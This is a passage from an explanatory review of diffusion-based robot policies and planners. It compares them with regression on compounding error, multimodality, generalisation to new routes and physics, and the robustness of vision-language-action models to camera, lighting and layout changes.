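The exact figures are less reliable than the overall pattern. In another of Pan and colleagues' tables, the same U-Net scores 64 per cent on this task with regression, 70 per cent with flow matching and 64 per cent with MIP, so the advantage over regression nearly disappears. The advantage was clearer with the two transformer networks. One scored 39 per cent with regression, 75 with flow matching and 88 with MIP, and the other scored 36, 54 and 69 per cent. MIP also matched flow matching when Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained robot model. On the hardest group of tasks, flow matching reached 81.6 per cent, MIP 82.2 and regression 78.0.

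Success rates measure compounding error only indirectly, since a policy can fail for other reasons. To measure it more directly, Pan and colleagues disturbed the expert's actions slightly and recorded how much each policy's next action changed. On the simulated block-pushing task, the change was up to 0.90 times the size of the disturbance for the regression policy and 0.45 times for flow matching, averaged over 100 states. The difference was smaller on Tool-Hang, at 1.71 for regression and 1.41 for flow matching. Regression may therefore overreact to small deviations, although a smaller reaction is not always the right one, as systems A and B show.

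Flow matching and MIP also produced actions closer to combinations of what the expert had done in similar states, even though all the methods predicted the expert's actions about equally well on held-out data. Pan and colleagues call this *manifold adherence*. It resembles image models' tendency to produce realistic pictures, and it is the best evidence here that something in the denoising procedure helps after a small error. But MIP has the same tendency with only two steps and no random sampling, and Pan and colleagues do not know what causes it.

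These experiments cover policies that imitate short sequences of actions. Pan and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to long-horizon planning, so Diffuser's design has not been tested as carefully.

### Several good actions

A strong argument for crediting diffusion itself is that there is often more than one good action. Suppose half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left, recorded as −1, and half on the right, recorded as +1. Researchers call such data *multimodal*. Regression minimises its squared error by predicting 0, which leads straight into the obstacle. A diffusion policy can learn to choose either −1 or +1 and avoid 0.

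Diffusion also works well with chunking. A policy that chose left or right independently at each of eight steps, with equal odds, would choose the same side every time in only 1 of 128 attempts. Generating the eight actions together lets the policy commit to one side. Chi and colleagues report that their policy did this when pushing the simulated block, going left in some runs and right in others.

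Chi and colleagues also tested the diffusion policy on a simulated kitchen task, where the demonstrators completed four jobs in varying orders. The policy completed four jobs in 96 to 99 per cent of runs, depending on the network, while the best earlier method did so in 44 per cent. But Pan and colleagues' regression policies, which used modern networks and chunking, reached 86 to 94 per cent on the same task, so most of diffusion's apparent advantage there probably came from the network and the chunking. In another task, pushing two blocks in either order, the diffusion policy succeeded in 94 per cent of runs with a transformer but only 11 per cent with a convolutional network.

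Pan and colleagues looked for multimodal behaviour by sampling many actions from a flow-matching policy in states where several actions seemed reasonable. In each state, the samples formed a single cluster, and in the block-pushing task they all went to one side, unlike in Chi and colleagues' example. They then had the policy execute the average of 64 samples. If the samples had been split between left and right, success should have fallen sharply, but it fell only from 97 to 95 per cent in block pushing, from 99 to 97 per cent in the kitchen and from 80 to 76 per cent on Tool-Hang.

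Finally, Pan and colleagues replaced the Tool-Hang demonstrations with runs of a trained policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Flow matching still beat regression, by 72 to 64 per cent, compared with 78 to 58 per cent on the original demonstrations. They conclude that multimodal data cannot explain the whole gap. It may explain a substantial part, though, since the gap shrank from 20 points to 8.

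They accept that regression fails when the same state appears with two different actions. They think this is rare in current benchmarks, because a few hundred demonstrations seldom include two nearly identical observations with conflicting actions. A regression policy can learn to go left in one state and right in a slightly different one. Conflicts could be more common in larger datasets covering many tasks, where diffusion's ability to represent several actions for the same state might matter more.

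The theory also suggests that diffusion might help even when the expert always acts in the same way. In the example with systems A and B, a policy could choose at random between the two expert responses, −1.2 and 0.95, giving each step an even chance of removing the deviation. After ten steps, only 1 run in 1,024 would still be off course, although its deviation would have grown about 2,100 times. The amount of randomness has to grow with the deviation, which diffusion policies can represent and simple policies cannot.

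There is little sign that current robot policies benefit from starting with random noise. When Pan and colleagues replaced that noise with zeros, which makes a flow-matching policy deterministic, its success rate changed by at most 2 percentage points on the three tasks they tested.

### Recalling recorded actions

A different explanation is that diffusion policies mostly repeat actions from their training data. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) proposes that the policy in effect finds the training image most similar to the current one and recalls the actions paired with it. When the researchers showed a policy pictures of cats and dogs, it still produced a sequence of actions from its training data.

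The Action Lookup Table is a simpler policy than a diffusion policy and explicitly looks up recorded actions. An image encoder finds the training image closest to what the robot currently sees, and the robot executes the actions recorded with that image. The policy also raises a warning when even the closest image is too different, which an ordinary diffusion policy does not do.

Recalling recorded actions could limit compounding error in familiar surroundings. If the robot drifts slightly, the nearest recording may come from a demonstration that passed through the new position, and its actions lead back to the task. Recall doesn't protect against errors far from the demonstrations. Shown a picture of a cat, for example, the robot makes a smooth, realistic movement that has nothing to do with the scene.

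Precise tasks seem to need more than recalling recorded actions. Pan and colleagues tested a policy that blends the actions recorded in the five most similar states. On Tool-Hang, it never succeeded when it chose one action at a time, and its success rate was 4 per cent with chunks of 8 actions, 12 per cent with chunks of 16 and 2 per cent with chunks of 32. Regression and flow matching did far better, so they must have learned something that this kind of lookup misses. The result may not apply to the Action Lookup Table, which retrieves a single recorded sequence and measures similarity with a trained image encoder.

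## Whether plans hold when the world differs from the training data

A policy that mostly recalls recorded actions has little to guide it when no recording fits the situation. How far a diffusion planner can go beyond its recordings depends on what is new. A new route through the same maze only requires joining familiar pieces, because the walls and physics are the same. A weakened motor changes what every action does, so even familiar pieces may fail. Researchers call success in both cases generalisation, but only the weakened motor is distribution shift in the strict sense, and a planner that can find new routes may still fail when a motor weakens.

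### New routes from familiar pieces

Janner and colleagues trained a version of Diffuser only on straight-line trajectories. It could then generate V-shaped ones, which followed one line to where it crossed another and continued along the second. They illustrate this with a picture and give no success rate.

Diffuser can do this because each denoising step works locally. Suppose its filters cover 9 columns at a time and the plan has 100 columns. The plan then contains 92 overlapping windows, and 84 look like pieces of a straight-line recording. Only the 8 that span the corner look different from the training data. If the filters covered all 100 columns at once, the only window would include the corner, and no recording would resemble it.

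Inpainting determines where the corner goes by fixing the start of the plan on one line and the goal on the other. The first line therefore fits the beginning of the plan and the second fits the end. The plan can switch between them without a jump in position only where they cross.

The plan can still fail at the corner. The recorded agents passed through the crossing in different directions, so if the state includes velocity, as in Maze2D, the two recordings share a position but no complete state. The planner has to generate a turn that no recording contains, and the change in velocity may be too sudden for any agent to execute.

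Compositional planners use recombination deliberately. They learn from short segments, then generate several overlapping segments at once and make them join. For five video frames u₁ to u₅, covered by two segments that share u₃, the usual formula is

p(u₁, …, u₅) = p(u₁, u₂, u₃) · p(u₃, u₄, u₅) / p(u₃)

This is correct for clean frames if the past affects the future only through u₃. Zhang and colleagues, whose planner generates plans as video, prove that it generally fails for noisy frames. Earlier compositional planners had applied it throughout denoising.

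Suppose a robot goes through a left or a right door, with equal probability, and frame u₃ shows it in the doorway. A clean frame reveals which door it is, so the segments before and after it use the same door. Under heavy noise, the frame doesn't reveal the door, and according to the formula the two segments use different doors in half of all cases, which never happens in the data. If the noisy frame still identifies the door with 90 per cent certainty, the mismatch rate is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 per cent. Later denoising steps have to repair these mismatches.

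For this reason, Zhang and colleagues match the model's estimates of the clean frames instead. In a toy test, they trained a model on arcs of a circle and combined three arcs into a three-petaled flower. Their method closed the gaps that the older method left between the arcs. They also report that it succeeded more often than an earlier compositional method on robot tasks whose combinations of start and goal were absent from the training data.

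If the frame shared by two clips is a still picture, the arm may still have to change speed suddenly where the clips meet, as at the corner of the V, because the picture does not show how fast the arm is moving.

### Plans longer than the recordings

Diffuser can generate a plan longer than any trajectory in its training data, but the plan may not be good. Chen, Hamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extendable Planning via Multiscale Diffusion* that diffusion planners cannot plan beyond the trajectory lengths in their training data. The benchmark they built to measure this problem uses mazes where the training trajectories last 130 to 160 steps, while the goal can be up to 1,000 steps away.

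One solution is to make longer training trajectories out of short ones. A diffusion model trained on the short trajectories generates a bridge that continues from the end of one of them. The procedure then searches for another trajectory that passes close to the bridge, generates a better bridge between the two trajectories, and joins all three pieces. Other learned models fill in the actions and rewards.

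After five rounds of adding one short recording at a time, trajectories averaged about 700 steps. Coverage of start–goal pairs rose from less than 5 per cent in the original recordings to more than 65 per cent in the extended ones.

Chen and colleagues trained three planners on data from seven such rounds. One was Diffuser, and another was a hierarchical planner that generates subgoals first. The third, their own HM-Diffuser, uses one network for several levels of subgoals and sets the number of levels based on the start and goal.

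| Maze | Diffuser, short data | Diffuser, extended data | Hierarchical planner, extended data | HM-Diffuser, extended data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 45.8 | 114.4 | 144.3 | 166.9 |
| Giant | 77.2 | 114.6 | 138.4 | 177.4 |
| XXLarge | 14.1 | 23.0 | 56.4 | 82.1 |

In the Large maze, extending the data accounts for 69 of the 121 points between the first and last columns. In the XXLarge maze, four times the size, it accounts for only 9 of 68. Diffuser apparently cannot make good use of very long trajectories even when trained on them. The comparison does not include a hierarchical planner trained on the short data, so it is unclear how much the hierarchy would help by itself.

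The improvements were smaller outside the mazes. With recordings cut into 10-step pieces, HM-Diffuser averaged 59.2 in the simulated kitchen, compared with 43.8 for Diffuser on short data. For a two-legged walker, the averages were 60.5 and 54.4. Walking may benefit less because it is repetitive and has no distant goal.

Joining trajectories this way is also risky because the procedure chooses recordings by their distance from the bridge, and two points on opposite sides of a thin wall are close together. The procedure does not test the joined trajectories by executing them, so a bridge could run through the wall and become training data. Chen and colleagues expect better stitching to improve their results.

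### New goals and self-generated data

Liang, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *AdaptDiffuser*, included a feasibility check when they trained a planner on its own plans. Their method prepares Diffuser for new goals as follows:

1. Use guidance to generate plans for a range of goals.
2. Discard the planned actions, and work out new ones that should lead from each planned state to the next.
3. Run these actions through a transition model, and compare the resulting states with the planned ones.
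4. Reject plans for which the difference is too large, and keep those of the rest that earn a high reward.
5. Fine-tune the diffusion model on the plans that remain, and repeat.

Liang and colleagues call the filter in steps 2 to 4 a discriminator, though it is a set of fixed rules, not a trained network. Suppose a plan moves the point through a wall at 0.1 units per step. An accurate transition model predicts that the point stops at the wall. Three steps later, the planned and predicted positions are 0.3 units apart, so the discriminator can reject the plan.

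This check matters because retraining on guided plans has the same effect as raising the guidance scale. The discriminator counteracts this by scoring what the actions lead to instead of what the planner generated. The check is only as reliable as the transition model used to determine those outcomes. Using the true simulator gives the planner the benefit of new trials, which the offline setting rules out, while with a learned model, plans that exploit its errors will pass. Liang and colleagues skipped the check for the locomotion tasks because the planned and actual states were already close.

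On familiar tasks, AdaptDiffuser raised Diffuser's average score from 119.5 to 144.3 in Maze2D and from 77.5 to 83.4 in locomotion. A test with a robot arm is better evidence about new goals. The training recordings showed the arm stacking blocks, and the new task was to move each block to its own place. Across two versions of this task, the average score rose from 31.7 to 37.5, or 18 per cent. Liang and colleagues highlight the 27.9 per cent improvement from the version with the larger gain.

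The AdaptDiffuser paper also tests the planners in a maze with a gold coin added for the agent to collect on its way to the goal. In the example shown, Diffuser's new path hit a wall and AdaptDiffuser's did not.

Self-generated data helped least when recorded data was scarce. In the largest D4RL maze, AdaptDiffuser led Diffuser by 45 points with all the recorded data, 16 with half and 8 with a fifth. A planner has to build its own examples from what it has already learned, so having less recorded data may limit how much they help. But the runs with less data also had only a quarter of the training steps, which may explain part of the drop.

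None of these tests involved moving a wall. If a planner receives no information about the walls, moving one will not change the plans it generates from a given start. A designer who knows about the change can add a constraint during denoising, as SafeDiffuser does for obstacles, but the diffusion model will still tend to generate routes that suited the old maze.

### Changed physics

A damaged motor makes part of what the planner learned wrong, and Diffuser's design makes that part hard to correct. For a given start, the probability of a trajectory is the product of two factors:

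p(states, actions) = p(actions) · p(states | actions)

The first factor describes which actions the recorded agent chose, and the second describes what those actions led to. The damage changes the second factor. Diffuser learns the product of the two factors with a single network, so a designer cannot update its physics without also changing its behaviour.

Replanning can hide a fault when the task is easy. Suppose an action of 1 used to move the point 1 unit but now moves it only 0.5. Diffuser plans to reach a target 1 unit away in a single step, but the point gets only halfway. If Diffuser replans after every step, the remaining distance halves each time, and after five steps the point is within about 0.03 units of the target. A walking robot might fall over before replanning could correct the error.

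*Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (Zhou, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024) separates the two factors. In its planner, D-MPC, one diffusion model proposes action sequences and another predicts the states that would follow from each. A learned function scores the results, and D-MPC executes the first action of the highest-scoring sequence before planning again.

Both D-MPC and Diffuser adapted to new goals. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded a two-legged walker for keeping its body at a chosen height, D-MPC made it lunge, balance or jump, depending on the height, and Diffuser did about as well.

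The two planners differed in how much of each was fine-tuned when the physics changed. Zhou and colleagues limited the torque at one of the walker's foot joints to simulate a fault, then recorded 100 episodes with the fault. They fine-tuned only the dynamics model in D-MPC, but had to fine-tune all of Diffuser.

| Planner | No fault | Fault | Fault, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-MPC | 76.2 | 22.7 | 30.7 |
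| Diffuser | 72.9 | 25.9 | 6.8 |

Before fine-tuning, D-MPC lost 70 per cent of its score and Diffuser lost 65 per cent, so separating the factors gave no protection. Fine-tuning then helped D-MPC but made Diffuser much worse. The recordings used for fine-tuning came from a controller trained for a healthy body, so Diffuser probably learned to imitate that controller's poor walking along with the new physics.

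D-MPC recovered only 8 of the 53 points it had lost. One likely reason is that its proposals still suited a healthy body. Better predictions help D-MPC choose among the proposals, but they cannot add a gait that no proposal contains. The test covers one fault in one simulated body and includes no method without a planner, so it does not show whether diffusion planners tolerate faults better or worse than other offline methods.

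Separate models also let Zhou and colleagues test the learned physics on unfamiliar behaviour. They trained dynamics models on recordings of moderate quality and tested them on action sequences from better and worse controllers. Over 256 steps, a diffusion model that predicts the whole sequence at once was more accurate than models that predict one step at a time, especially when the actions were fairly similar to those in training. The physics was the same in all these recordings, so the advantage may not extend to changes in the physics, such as a damaged motor.

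### Training on generated failures

Diffusion can also help before the world changes, by generating difficult cases for a policy to practise on. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the usual guidance so that it steers towards low returns:

p̃(τ) ∝ p(τ) · exp(−c · Z(τ))

Here Z is the return and c sets how strongly the guidance lowers it. The policy first acts in its environment, and the diffusion model learns from the resulting trajectories. The model then generates trajectories in which the policy does badly, and the policy trains on those. This cycle repeats until training ends. The finished agent is an ordinary policy that does not generate plans.

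The aim is to improve conditional value at risk, with α as the worst fraction of cases. Another way to write this measure explains why it protects against changes in the world:

CVaR(Z) = min E[ξ · Z], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

The factor ξ makes some trajectories more likely and others less likely, and the minimum is over all such changes within the limits. With α at 0.1, no trajectory can become more than ten times as likely. The risky plan from the earlier example returns 20 in 95 per cent of cases and −100 in the rest. The worst allowed change raises the failures from 5 to 50 per cent, which gives an average of −40, the same conditional value at risk as before. A policy that does well by this measure will also do well in any altered world within the limits, such as one where a rare slip becomes ten times as common.

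The limits exclude events that never happened in training, because multiplying a probability of zero by ten still gives zero. If a motor never failed during training, a high conditional value at risk guarantees nothing about how the policy will act when one fails. A diffusion model can generate trajectories unlike any in its training data, but these may include physically impossible failures, and training on them could make the policy too cautious.

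Foffano and colleagues changed the physical parameters of simulated bodies and report that their policies performed better than those from earlier robust methods. Unlike the offline planners above, their method needs new trials throughout training.

### New cameras, lighting and layouts

Robots that rely on cameras also face changes in how a scene looks, even when the physics stays the same. These changes can happen without an attacker, such as when someone moves a lamp or bumps the camera.

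*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera pictures and a written instruction into robot actions. These are policies rather than planners, but some use flow matching to generate their actions. Fei and colleagues changed one aspect at a time of the simulated tasks in an earlier benchmark, LIBERO. The table shows success rates in per cent for four of the ten models. OpenVLA-OFT predicts actions by regression, π0 uses flow matching, and π0-fast generates actions as a series of tokens, as a language model does with text.

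| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 85.5 |
| Camera position | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 66.4 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 24.8 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 73.0 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 67.7 |
| Sensor noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 75.8 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 70.3 |

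π0, the flow-matching model, had the highest success rate of the four models under sensor noise, but π0-fast's rate fell by fewer points. With a moved camera or a different starting pose, π0 did worst. Generating actions by removing noise therefore gave π0 no general protection against a changed scene.

The models differ in too many ways to attribute π0's failures to flow matching. Other design choices can matter a lot. For example, when the external camera was moved, the version of OpenVLA-OFT that also had a camera on the robot's wrist succeeded more than three times as often as the version without one.

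*StarVLA-α* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer comparison of ways to generate actions because it changes only the part that produces actions and keeps the pretrained vision-language model, data and training settings the same. On RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots, the team trained on both ordinary and randomised scenes. Success rates in the randomised scenes were 88.3 per cent for regression, 88.5 and 88.8 per cent for two versions of flow matching, and 83.2 per cent for tokens. On a set of 24 humanoid tasks, regression reached 53.8 per cent and the flow-matching versions 52.8 and 48.9 per cent.

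Flow matching thus had no clear advantage over regression, as Pan and colleagues also found on most of their tasks. However, the training data included the randomised scenes, so the RoboTwin result measures how well the models handle familiar variation.

A model can also appear robust because it ignores the input that changed. Rewording the instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate only from 97.1 to 81.5 per cent. When Fei and colleagues removed the instructions, performance on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, the success rate fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry on with the original task. Similarly, several models performed well with extra objects on the table but much worse when the target object had moved, which suggests that they had memorised where it usually was.

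Newer models still have large weaknesses, but they differ in which changes affect them most. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost only 0.5 points under sensor noise, but a moved camera cut its success rate from 88.6 to 9.8 per cent. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2 per cent with a changed starting pose but only 58.4 per cent with a changed layout. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a model with no extra training for the altered scenes reached 94.9 per cent with new lighting, 65.7 per cent with a moved camera and 60.8 per cent with a new starting pose.

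*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) offers one explanation for the trouble with cameras and starting poses. Many models express actions in coordinates fixed to the room. If a gripper points along the first axis, moving it 5 centimetres forward is (5, 0). After a quarter turn, moving it forward the same distance is (0, 5), so the model has to learn the two as separate actions. In coordinates that turn with the gripper, both are (5, 0).

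The paper's own model infers local coordinates from what it observes. It reached 69.7 per cent with a moved camera, 66.0 with a new starting pose and 82.1 with a new layout, with the largest improvements in the first two cases. A diffusion planner could also use such coordinates, because they change what the numbers in a plan mean, not how the model generates them.
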